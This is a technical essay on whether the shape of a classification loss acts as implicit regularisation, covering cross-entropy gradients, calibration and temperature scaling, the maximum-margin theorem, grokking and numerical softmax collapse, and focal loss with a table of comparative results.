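# Implicit regularisation through the shape of the training loss, and whether it reduces overfitting

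## What a classification loss is and what counts as overfitting

A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. A loss function compares the model's output for an example with the correct label and gives a number that is lower the better the two agree. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average of these numbers. A model overfits when it fits its training examples, including their accidental patterns and labelling errors, much better than it fits new ones. Practitioners usually try to prevent this by adding something to training, such as a penalty on large weights. Implicit regularisation through the loss is the idea that the loss formula can have some of the same effect with nothing added, because it determines how strongly training keeps adjusting the model when an output is already nearly right.

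### From logits to a loss

Take a network that has to tell cats, dogs and foxes apart. For every picture it produces three raw scores, the logits, one for each class. Suppose a picture of a cat gets the logits $z = (2, 1, 0)$. The softmax function turns $K$ logits into $K$ probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Exponentiating gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the network assigns 0.665 to cat, 0.245 to dog and 0.090 to fox. The label takes the form of a one-hot vector, here $y = (1, 0, 0)$, with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 everywhere else. Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, is $-\sum_k y_k \log p_k$. The zeros in $y$ remove every term except one, which leaves

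$$L = -\log p$$

where $p$, without a subscript, is the correct-class probability. For the cat picture the loss is $-\log 0.665 = 0.41$, using natural logarithms. Had the network given "cat" a probability of only 0.01, the loss would have been 4.6.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient $\nabla L$, which is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight in the network, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

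Cross-entropy is a good loss to minimise because, averaged over the true distribution of the data, it is lowest exactly when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates this standard result. But a training set is a finite sample. If each picture in it appears with a single label, the loss on that sample is lowest when the model is certain of every label, including the wrong ones.

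### The pull on the correct logit

The weights affect the loss only through the logits, so the derivative with respect to the logits shows what a loss asks for. Cross-entropy in terms of logits is

$$L = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

with $z_y$ the logit of the correct class. Differentiating with respect to $z_y$ gives $-1$ from the first term and $e^{z_y} / \sum_j e^{z_j} = p$ from the second. The pull, meaning minus this derivative, is therefore $1 - p$. A positive pull raises the correct logit and a negative one lowers it. For every other class the derivative is simply $p_k$, so the whole gradient is the softmax output minus the one-hot label; *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) has the derivation line by line.

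In the cat example the gradient is $(-0.335, 0.245, 0.090)$. One step of size 1 applied directly to the logits would take them to $(2.33, 0.76, -0.09)$, raising $p$ from 0.665 to 0.77 and cutting the loss from 0.41 to 0.26. In a real network, the step instead changes weights that all pictures share, so fitting one picture also shifts the outputs for others.

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's logit has magnitude $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that class. The magnitude is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$, 0.1 at $p = 0.9$, and 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. It reaches zero only at $p = 1$, which no finite logits produce, so scaling up the logits always lowers the loss on a correctly classified example.

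The same measure works for any differentiable loss $f(p)$ that depends only on the correct-class probability. Since $\partial p / \partial z_y = p(1-p)$, the chain rule gives

$$\text{pull} = -f'(p)\, p\,(1-p)$$

and for cross-entropy, where $f'(p) = -1/p$, the factor $p$ cancels. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, read this as a product of the error, $1-p$, and a "gate", $-f'(p)\,p$, which for cross-entropy equals 1 at every level of confidence. A loss whose gate shrinks near $p = 1$ goes easier on well-fitted examples, and one whose gate turns negative there pushes them back. (A loss that also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong classes needs its derivative taken directly.) The formula leaves open which shape is best. Wang, Liu and colleagues, who fine-tune language models, complain that the pull of cross-entropy at high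 confidence is too *weak*.

### Three things that go by the name of overfitting

The most familiar measure of overfitting is the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) trained a network with cross-entropy and no added regularisation on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. After 50 passes through the data, the network got 4% of the training images and 12.4% of the held-out validation images wrong, a gap of 8.4 percentage points. After 4,000 passes, the errors were 0% and 8.9%. The gap had grown slightly, to 8.9 points, even though the classifier had become clearly better at unseen images. Conversely, a regulariser can shrink the gap just by worsening the fit to the training set, so the gap is of little use without the test accuracy.

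In that run, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. This is overfitting in a second sense, where test loss, the average cross-entropy on unseen examples, gets worse but accuracy does not. Guo and colleagues saw it in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. Test error fell from 29% to 27% while test loss was rising.

Average test loss can rise without any prediction changing. Suppose a two-class model assigns class A a probability of 0.9 on each of ten test pictures, nine of which belong to A. Its accuracy is 90%. The loss is $-\log 0.9 = 0.105$ on each correct prediction and $-\log 0.1 = 2.30$ on the mistake, which gives an average of 0.33. Multiplying all the logits by three raises the odds for A from 9 to 1 to 729 to 1, and the probability from 0.9 to 0.9986. The model still predicts A every time, so its accuracy is unchanged. The loss on each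 correct prediction falls to 0.0014, but the loss on the mistake rises to 6.59, and the average doubles to 0.66. On training pictures that the model already classifies correctly with probability 0.9, the same scaling would only reduce the loss, from 0.105 to 0.0014, so training with cross-entropy favours it.

*Overfitting Mechanism and Avoidance in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) attributes a rising validation loss, with validation accuracy almost flat, to larger inputs to the softmax. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports a related pattern in language models. A one-billion-parameter model was trained for 64 passes over the same 1.5 billion tokens of text, and its validation loss began to rise while its scores on multiple-choice tests kept improving. Those scores depend on how much more likely the right option is than the alternatives, and that margin kept widening.

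The third sense is overconfidence. A model is calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, 80% are right. To estimate how far a model is from this, researchers sort its predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, compare accuracy with average confidence inside each bin, and average the differences, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the $n$ predictions:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

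The ten-picture model starts with a calibration error of zero, because its confidence and accuracy are both 90%. Tripling raises its confidence to 99.9% but leaves its accuracy unchanged, so the error becomes about 10 percentage points. Guo and colleagues measured an error of 16.5% for their 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, against 4.9% for LeNet, a much older five-layer design. Small differences in calibration error are somewhat unreliable, because the value depends on the choice of bins and, as Wang (2023) points out in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, binning discards detail.

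### Why better calibration is weak evidence

Temperature scaling reduces a classifier's overconfidence by dividing all the logits by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax. After training, one freezes the network and picks the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out data. A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that, among methods that apply a linear map to the logits, only temperature scaling guarantees this. For the ten pictures, $T = 3$ exactly undoes the tripling and brings the test loss back to 0.33. On the 110-layer CIFAR-100 network, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%.

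*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits the expected loss into two parts. The calibration error is the amount that the best possible remapping of the model's outputs would remove. The refinement error is the rest, and reflects how well the outputs separate the classes. In the ten-picture example, the refinement error is 0.33 before and after the tripling, so the whole increase in loss is calibration error. Temperature scaling can reduce only the calibration error. When Berta and colleagues tracked both parts in an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the refinement error was still falling after the total validation loss had begun to rise. Someone who stops training at the lowest validation loss therefore stops before the refinement error reaches its minimum, and could have repaired the calibration afterwards.

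So a new loss may lower the calibration error, and even the test loss, by doing no more than a well-chosen $T$ would have done. In *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021) compared plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 with label smoothing, which trains towards a mixture of the correct label and the uniform distribution. The calibration error was 19.5% for cross-entropy and 2.3% for label smoothing, but after temperature scaling the figures were 1.35% and 1.37%. Test accuracy was about a point lower with label smoothing, 63.7% against 64.6%. They had also chosen the smoothing strength by its calibration error on the test data, which biases the 2.3% downwards. On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy had the lower calibration error after scaling, 0.95% against 2.54%. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports a similar reversal for networks trained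 on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and tested on corrupted pictures. Label smoothing gave the best calibration before scaling, and training without it gave the best calibration after.

Overconfidence may still be a symptom of overfitting in the ordinary sense. A network that has memorised its training set makes highly confident predictions on it, and remains confident on new data, where it is less often right. Consistent with this, Berta and colleagues note that models that see a large dataset only once are often well calibrated, and tend to become less so when fine-tuned repeatedly on a smaller dataset. Mattei and Loureiro are more cautious. Large networks can fit the training data completely without losing test accuracy, and in theoretical work on logistic regression with many parameters, calibration does not simply get worse as parameters are added. If calibration error drops,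 I would check test accuracy, and test loss after temperature scaling, before concluding that overfitting has decreased.

### Explicit and implicit regularisation

An explicit regulariser is something a person adds to training to limit overfitting. A simple example is a weight penalty, where training minimises $L(w) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ and $\lambda$ controls how strongly large weights are penalised. *Effective Regularization Through Loss-Function Metalearning* (Gonzalez and Miikkulainen, 2020) describes adding such a term to the loss as the traditional meaning of regularisation, and also defines regularisation more broadly as any change meant to reduce error on new data but not training error. This includes label smoothing and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

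"Implicit regularisation" has two senses, and most of the literature uses it for an effect of the optimiser. A large network usually has many weight settings that fit the training set equally well, and training has to select one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines implicit regularisation as the preference that comes from the training algorithm, the starting point, the way the model is parameterised and the path training takes, with no penalty in the objective. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Dynamics in Neural Networks with Exponential Spline Activations* (2026) defines it in much the same way. The clearest example is a theorem by Soudry and colleagues. If a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent on cross-entropy turns its weights towards the separator with the widest margin, the one that keeps the nearest training points as far away as possible,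 even though the loss has no explicit term for the margin. In their simulation Adam, another popular optimiser, ended up at a different separator. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that the preference need not be helpful.

In the other sense, which matters more here, the limit comes from the loss. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen observe that every regularisation technique changes the gradients used in training, and conclude that one might as well change the loss directly. They analyse loss functions that balance a pull towards zero training error against a push away from it. One can see this kind of limit in the curve of the loss for a single example, before choosing an optimiser.

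The two senses are hard to separate in an experiment. The margin theorem requires a loss whose gradient decays exponentially as the logits grow. With squared error on a problem that has many exact solutions, gradient descent starting from zero finds the solution with the smallest we norm, and Soudry and colleagues cite later work in which losses with much heavier tails did not lead to the widest margin. Explicit penalties also change the optimiser's implicit bias, an interaction that *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025) analyses mathematically. Changing the loss therefore changes both the objective and the solution the optimiser tends towards, and a difference in test accuracy does not show which change was responsible.

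Some researchers do not separate losses from regularisers. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compares nine training objectives and treats them all as variations on one pattern, a term that rewards a high logit for the correct class combined with something that restrains the growth of the logits. In cross-entropy, the first is $-z_y$ and the second is $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Many regularisers just add another restraining term. The paper describes dropout as regularising both implicitly, through the noise it adds to training, and explicitly, because it moves the minimum of the loss. The paper's logit penalty, $-\log p + \beta \lVert z \rVert^2$, can be read either as cross-entropy with an explicit regulariser or as a single loss minimised by a prediction short of certainty, and gradient descent takes the same steps either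 way.

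## Why cross-entropy keeps asking for more confidence

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, making it more confident always lowers the cross-entropy further. No finite weights minimise the loss, so the weights keep growing even as training slows down. Theory describes this growth precisely for linear classifiers, where it has both useful and harmful effects.

### Why scaling up lowers the training loss

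Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{z_y}$ expresses the loss through the gaps between the correct logit and the others:

$$L = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_j)}\Bigr)$$

If the correct logit is the largest, every gap is positive. Multiplying all the logits by the same number above 1 widens every gap, so every exponential shrinks and the loss falls. For the cat picture with logits $(2, 1, 0)$, the gaps are 1 and 2 and the loss is 0.41. Doubling the logits lowers it to 0.14, and multiplying them by ten lowers it to 0.00005. If the label were "dog", one gap would be $-1$, and the same scaling would raise the loss from 1.41 to 2.14 and then to 10. Errors on the training set therefore limit how large the logits grow, but a network large enough to fit every training label, including the wrong ones, has no such errors left.

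Doubling the weights of a linear classifier doubles its logits, and doubling the last layer of a deep network does the same. To work around this and train networks to an actual minimum, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, altered cross-entropy so that it starts to deviate from the standard loss when the correct logit leads by 11 and reaches exactly zero at a lead of 13. This changes the loss by at most 0.000003 per class, and they report no noticeable effect on their results.

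### The maximum-margin theorem

The margin theorem of Soudry and colleagues covers linear classifiers that can separate their training data, and its proof starts from the fact that the weights then grow without limit. With two classes labelled $\pm 1$, a single weight vector $w$, and each input $x_n$ already multiplied by its label, a prediction is correct when $w \cdot x_n > 0$, and cross-entropy is $\sum_n \log(1 + e^{-w \cdot x_n})$. For any vector $w_*$ that separates the data, the dot product of $w_*$ with the gradient is a sum of strictly negative terms, so the gradient cannot be zero at any finite $w$. Gradient descent with small enough steps drives the gradient towards zero, which is possible only if the length of $w$ goes to infinity.

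The length of $w$ has no effect on which class the model predicts. Only the direction matters, and the theorem gives both:

$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_w \lVert w \rVert^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ w \cdot x_n \ge 1 \text{ for all } n$$

Here $t$ is the number of training steps, and the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The vector $\hat{w}$ is the maximum-margin separator.

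The reason is the exponential tail of the loss. A well-fitted example contributes roughly $e^{-w \cdot x_n} x_n$ to each update. Suppose that, when $w$ has length 1, example A has $w \cdot x = 1$ and example B has $w \cdot x = 2$. At length 5, B's exponential factor is 148 times smaller than A's, and at length 10 it is 22,000 times smaller. Late updates therefore come almost entirely from the examples nearest the boundary. The direction of $w$ becomes a positive combination of those examples, which characterises the maximum-margin solution. The same formula explains why $w$ grows logarithmically. If $w = \hat{w} \log t$, the nearest examples have $w \cdot x = \log t$ and a factor of $e^{-\log t} = 1/t$, which is also about how much $\log t$ grows in one step.

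The training loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, but the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks only like $1/\log t$. Between a thousand steps and a million, the loss drops about a thousandfold while that distance halves. Further training can therefore improve the classifier long after the loss looks negligible. Soudry and colleagues also prove a version for $K$ classes, where each class has its own weight vector and each vector grows like $\log t$.

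The theorem also implies that test loss will rise, for the same reason that tripling the logits raised it in the ten-picture example. The loss on a misclassified example is roughly proportional to the length of $w$, so it grows like $\log t$. One validation example that $\hat{w}$ misclassifies is enough to make the validation loss grow this way, even if the error rate is still falling.

The long CIFAR-10 run described earlier fits this pattern. The norm of the last layer's weights was 13.6 after 50 passes, 20.3 after 400 and 27.5 after 4,000. It grew by 6.7 when training time increased eightfold and by 7.2 when it then increased tenfold, which is about what logarithmic growth would give. The match is only suggestive, because that network was not linear.

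### The extension to deep networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend the result to networks in which multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. Many standard networks have this property once one removes their bias terms, and $L$ is then the number of layers. Since larger weights alone would increase the raw margin, Lyu and Li divide it by the weight norm:

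$$\bar{\gamma}(\theta) = \frac{\min_n q_n(\theta)}{\lVert \theta \rVert^L}$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $q_n$ is the margin on example $n$. They prove that once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every example is correct, a smoothed version of $\bar{\gamma}$ never decreases, and that the difference between the two vanishes over time. The weight norm grows like $(\log t)^{1/L}$, so the logits, which scale with its $L$-th power, again grow like $\log t$.

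The guarantee about where the weights end up is weaker for deep networks than for linear models. The weights approach directions that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, but such a direction may not have the widest margin available. For networks with ReLU activation, the proof also assumes infinitely small steps.

Lyu and Li trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits from MNIST. With a constant step size, the normalised margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 and the training loss dropped below $10^{-800}$. They also found that longer training made the networks' predictions noticeably harder to change with small alterations to training or test images.

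### Which test examples raise the loss

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, measured test loss separately for correctly and incorrectly classified images. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs (passes through the training set) and cut the learning rate tenfold after epoch 150 and again after epoch 250. Test loss rose markedly after epoch 150. The average loss on correctly classified images kept falling, so the misclassified images caused the whole increase. The predicted probabilities became more concentrated in both groups, which means the network was growing more confident in its mistakes.

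Confidence also rose on the training set, where more confidence did lower the loss. Training accuracy had reached 100% by epoch 300, yet over the next 50 epochs training still moved images from lower confidence bins into the highest one. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute the rising confidence to growing weights. As evidence, they compared the network's last-layer weights with those of three networks trained with focal loss, which reduces the gradient from well-fitted examples. The cross-entropy network started with the smallest weights in that layer, but between epochs 150 and 250 its weights became larger than those of the other three.

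Stopping at the lowest validation loss, at epoch 153, would have given a less accurate network, which misclassified 6.69% of the test images compared with 4.95% for the final network. Calibration error rose from 2.28% to 4.35%, but temperature scaling with $T = 2.5$ reduced it to 1.35% and cut the final test loss from 0.41 to 0.20. About half of that loss was therefore due to excess confidence that a single scaling parameter could remove. The validation loss also began to rise just as the learning rate fell, so the timing of the rise probably depends as much on the learning-rate schedule as on cross-entropy.

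### Whether the push is worth stopping

The logits grow and the margin widens as part of the same process, so a loss that stops the logits from growing may also stop the margin from widening. That would be a drawback where wide margins help, as they do, according to classical theory, when the data have little noise and the classes are far apart.

Neyshabur and colleagues provided early evidence that training without explicit regularisation can work well. They trained two-layer networks of increasing size on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to fit the training set perfectly, yet larger networks had lower test error. In a smaller experiment with 5% random labels, they still saw no significant overfitting. They suggested that the optimiser steered training towards simple solutions. However, they used the altered loss, which stops pushing for more confidence at a lead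 of 13, so the benefit did not depend on a loss that pushes indefinitely. A lead of 13 is still extreme confidence, and they did not test a loss that stops much earlier, say at $p = 0.9$.

*Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) reviews further evidence that models that fit even noisy data exactly can predict about as well as the best alternatives, though Belkin stresses that good predictions don't require an exact fit. Researchers originally proposed margins to explain why AdaBoost, an older learning method, overfits so little, but Belkin notes that the field never universally accepted this explanation.

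The case for stopping training early is strongest when labels are noisy. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyses a linear classifier with more parameters than training examples and partly random labels. If gradient descent stops at the right time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows. The test loss goes to infinity when training continues forever, and the calibration error stays above a fixed level.

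Accuracy can suffer as well. For a broad class of these problems, Wu and colleagues show that any classifier that fits all the training labels has an error rate above the best possible one by at least an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. Halving that amount means going from a thousand examples to a trillion. Early stopping needs only polynomially many examples. The stopping time in the proof depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the result shows what good tuning could achieve. Wu and colleagues' results are consistent with other work they cite, which identifies settings where the maximum-margin classifier generalises well despite noise.

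The accuracy result applies to every classifier that fits all the training labels, whatever loss it was trained with. A loss that held every training example at $p = 0.9$ would avoid the infinite test loss, but if the classifier still fitted all the wrong labels, the same lower bound on its error rate would apply. Training has to leave some labels unfitted to avoid the bound, as early stopping does. A weight penalty can do this too. Wu and colleagues prove that stopping after $t$ steps of size $\eta$ gives weights within 45 degrees of those that a penalty of strength $1/(\eta t)$ would give.

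Limiting the logits may still help by changing the direction of the weights. In the linear model studied in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026), training with weak logit regularisation first overfits, with the weights pointing in the direction they would take without regularisation. It reaches a solution that generalises only later, and the delay grows as the regularisation gets weaker.

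### What happens at extreme logits

This kind of delayed generalisation, in which a network fits its training set early but does well on new examples only much later, is called grokking. Experiments on grokking continue far past 100% training accuracy, so they are useful for studying the effects of unlimited logit growth. Most use modular arithmetic. For example, the network might train on some of the possible pairs $(a, b)$ and have to predict the remainder when $a + b$ is divided by 113. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) cautions that on other kinds of data, researchers have had to induce grokking by starting with weights much larger than usual. The findings may therefore have little bearing on ordinary image classifiers.

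One problem comes only from rounding. Let $m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds of the correct class, so that $p = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ to 1 gives exactly 1. Once $m$ passes 16.6, $e^{-m}$ is that small, so standard code computes $p = 1$, a loss of zero and a pull of zero. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the example of logits $(9, -9, -9)$, where the true pull is about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ and standard code returns zero. In 64-bit arithmetic the threshold is 36.7. In bf16, a 16-bit format, it is only 5.5, which corresponds to $p \approx 0.996$.

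*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) named this failure Softmax Collapse. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) separates it from underflow, a related failure in which the small exponentials themselves become zero. Softmax Collapse accidentally stops cross-entropy from pushing the correct logit up, but the gradients on the wrong logits remain.

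Prieto and colleagues trained a small network on 40% of the pairs modulo 113 with no regularisation, and its test accuracy never rose above chance. With more training data, test accuracy began to rise but stopped when the collapse set in, which happened later in 64-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit. They then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits. With this change, the network generalised from 40% of the pairs, still without regularisation, even as its weights grew substantially. The new loss has no finite optimum either, so rounding errors, rather than the lack of an optimum, had blocked generalisation.

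Rounding can also destroy what a network has learned. The optimiser Adam divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. When every example is past the threshold, the gradients nearly vanish and the average decays. If a few examples then slip back below the threshold, their gradients return at full size, and Adam takes a huge step because it divides them by a tiny number. On one arithmetic task without weight decay, Barron and colleagues saw such a step cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%. With a version of cross-entropy that computes the same gradients accurately, accuracy rose smoothly to 85%. The log-odds kept growing in that run, so their growth alone did not stop the network from improving.

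It can slow the improvement down, though. Prieto and colleagues found that after a network had fitted its training set, its updates mostly just scaled up the logits. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and the pure scaling direction reached 0.9. They removed the part of the gradient that lies along the current weights:

$$\nabla_{\perp} L = \nabla L - \frac{\theta \cdot \nabla L}{\theta \cdot \theta}\,\theta$$

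With this change, a small transformer reached 100% test accuracy on modular subtraction within 400 steps, without the usual long period of overfitting.

Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, separated the size of the logits from the size of the weights. Fixing the weight norm 15% higher made small networks take 3.4 times as long to generalise. Truong then kept the higher norm but divided the logits by a constant to restore their original scale before computing the loss. This removed 83% of the delay on one task and 89% on another, while barely changing the time needed to fit the training set. Under squared error, where the targets fix the scale of the outputs, the higher norm made training only 1.7 to 1.9 times as long.

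Even longer training can undo generalisation. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks that grokked and then, after about ten million steps without weight decay, lost their test performance on the same task. Their weights had been growing, but growth alone may not be the cause, because the rounding failures that Barron and colleagues describe also appear late in training without weight decay.

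Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, eventually stops the growth. Adam keeps its updates close to full size until the gradients fall below $\varepsilon$, a constant it adds to the running average to avoid dividing by zero. After that the updates shrink, and Barron and colleagues show that weight decay balances them at $m \approx \log(1/\varepsilon)$. The default $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ gives 18.4, just past the 32-bit threshold of 16.6. Cross-entropy training therefore settles at a probability of about 0.99999999, a point determined by an explicit regulariser (weight decay) and an optimiser setting ($\varepsilon$).

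## Losses that weight examples by how well they are already fitted

Weight decay limits the logits from outside the loss. The loss itself can also be altered by changing the gate, the factor $-f'(p)\,p$ that multiplies the error $1-p$ in the pull. Focal loss lowers the gate for examples the network already fits well, and mainly affects overconfidence and test loss. Generalised cross-entropy lowers it for examples the network fits badly, and mainly affects how readily the network memorises wrong labels.

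### Focal loss

Focal loss was not meant to reduce overfitting. Its original purpose, as *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) recounts, was to deal with class imbalance, where a flood of easy examples from one class can drown out the few hard ones from another. The loss is cross-entropy times a weight that shrinks as $p$ rises:

$$L = -(1-p)^\gamma \log p$$

The parameter $\gamma \ge 0$ sets how fast the weight shrinks, and $\gamma = 0$ gives back cross-entropy. The product rule gives

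$$f'(p) = -\frac{(1-p)^\gamma}{p} + \gamma (1-p)^{\gamma-1} \log p$$

and multiplying by $-p$ gives the gate:

$$g(p, \gamma) = (1-p)^\gamma - \gamma p (1-p)^{\gamma-1} \log p$$

Since the gate of cross-entropy is 1, the gradient of focal loss is the gradient of cross-entropy times $g$, for every logit and every weight in the network. With $\gamma = 2$, the two terms of $g$ at $p = 0.5$ are 0.25 and 0.35, so $g$ is 0.60. At $p = 0.9$ they are 0.010 and 0.019, so $g$ is 0.03. At $p = 0.1$ they are 0.81 and 0.41, so $g$ is 1.22 and focal loss has a larger gradient than cross-entropy.

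The second term appears because raising $p$ also shrinks the weight $(1-p)^\gamma$, which lowers the loss further. This term supplies about two-thirds of the gradient at $p = 0.9$, so the factor on the gradient differs from the weight on the loss. *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) treats this mismatch as a defect, because the size of an example's gradient no longer follows the network's uncertainty about it.

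For each $\gamma$, $g$ is greater than 1 below some threshold and less than 1 above it. Mukhoti and colleagues put this threshold at about 0.4 for $\gamma = 1$ and about 0.25 for $\gamma = 3$. Focal loss should therefore raise confidence faster than cross-entropy early in training and more slowly later, which agrees with the last-layer weight norms they measured on CIFAR-10.

A simplified calculation shows how much slower. Near certainty, $g$ is approximately $(\gamma+1)(1-p)^\gamma$. Suppose gradient descent with step size 1 acts directly on the correct logit of a single example. Under cross-entropy the log-odds $m$ then grow like $\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. Under focal loss they grow like

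$$m \approx \frac{\log\bigl((\gamma+1)^2\, t\bigr)}{\gamma+1}$$

After a million steps, cross-entropy would reach $p = 0.999999$ and focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ would reach 0.995. The logit grows three times more slowly under focal loss, but it keeps growing.

### The entropy bound and its limit

Mukhoti and colleagues explain the effect on confidence by relating focal loss to the entropy of the predicted probabilities, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest for a uniform one. For $\gamma \ge 1$, Bernoulli's inequality states that $(1-p)^\gamma \ge 1 - \gamma p$. Multiplying both sides by $-\log p$, which is never negative, gives

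$$-(1-p)^\gamma \log p \;\ge\; -\log p - \gamma\,(-p \log p) \;\ge\; -\log p - \gamma H$$

The last step holds because $-p \log p$ is one of the terms summed in $H$, and the others are not negative. Focal loss is therefore at least cross-entropy minus $\gamma H$, where subtracting $\gamma H$ rewards high entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that minimising focal loss also encourages less confident predictions.

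The bound only weakly supports that conclusion, and the gate is a better explanation. Minimising a quantity need not minimise its lower bound, and here the two have different minima. Cross-entropy minus an entropy bonus, the confidence penalty of the next section, is lowest at a prediction short of certainty. Focal loss on a one-hot label is positive for every $p$ below 1 and zero at $p = 1$, so its optimum is still certainty, as Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. With $\gamma = 2$, the middle expression is also negative whenever $p$ is above 0.5, which is where overconfidence occurs, so in that range the inequality adds nothing to the fact that focal loss is never negative.

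Focal loss has an optimum short of certainty when the network cannot tell apart examples with different labels. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) gives the example of 100 identical inputs, 80 labelled positive and 20 negative. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model predicts a 0.8 probability of a positive label, whereas focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ is lowest at a little over 0.62.

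They prove that training with focal loss is equivalent to adding a fixed layer that sharpens the probabilities, training with a loss whose optimum is the true probability, and then removing the layer. With two classes, the sharpening is close to temperature scaling with a temperature between $1/(\gamma+1)$ and $1/(\gamma + 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(\gamma+1))$, which for $\gamma = 2$ means between 0.33 and 0.41. Removing the layer leaves the model underconfident on its training data. Cross-entropy networks often need a temperature of 2 to 2.5 on new data, so this underconfidence roughly cancels their usual overconfidence. On this account, focal loss works much like temperature scaling, but the choice of $\gamma$ fixes its strength before the network's overconfidence can be measured.

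### Comparisons with other losses

Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on three image datasets and two text datasets. They tested cross-entropy, label smoothing with a strength of 0.05, and the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label. They also tested focal loss in two forms, one with $\gamma = 3$ for all examples and one with $\gamma = 5$ for examples whose $p$ is below 0.2 and $\gamma = 3$ for the rest. The table gives results for one network per dataset. Each cell has the test error, then the calibration error before and after temperature scaling, all in per cent.

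| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Brier score | Focal, $\gamma = 3$ | Focal, variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.95; 4.35 → 1.35 | 5.29; 2.96 → 1.67 | 5.00; 1.82 → 1.08 | 5.25; 1.48 → 1.42 | 4.98; 1.55 → 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.30; 17.52 → 3.42 | 23.43; 7.81 → 4.01 | 23.39; 6.52 → 3.64 | 22.75; 5.13 → 1.97 | 23.22; 4.50 → 2.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 49.81; 15.32 → 5.48 | 47.12; 15.23 → 6.51 | 53.20; 4.44 → 4.13 | 49.69; 1.87 → 1.87 | 49.06; 1.76 → 1.76 |
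| 20 Newsgroups (topic of a post) | 26.68; 17.92 → 2.39 | 26.03; 4.79 → 2.54 | 27.06; 13.58 → 3.22 | 29.26; 8.67 → 3.51 | 27.98; 6.92 → 2.19 |
| SST (tone of a film review) | 12.85; 7.37 → 2.62 | 13.23; 4.84 → 4.11 | 12.85; 9.01 → 2.79 | 12.19; 16.05 → 1.78 | 12.80; 9.19 → 1.83 |

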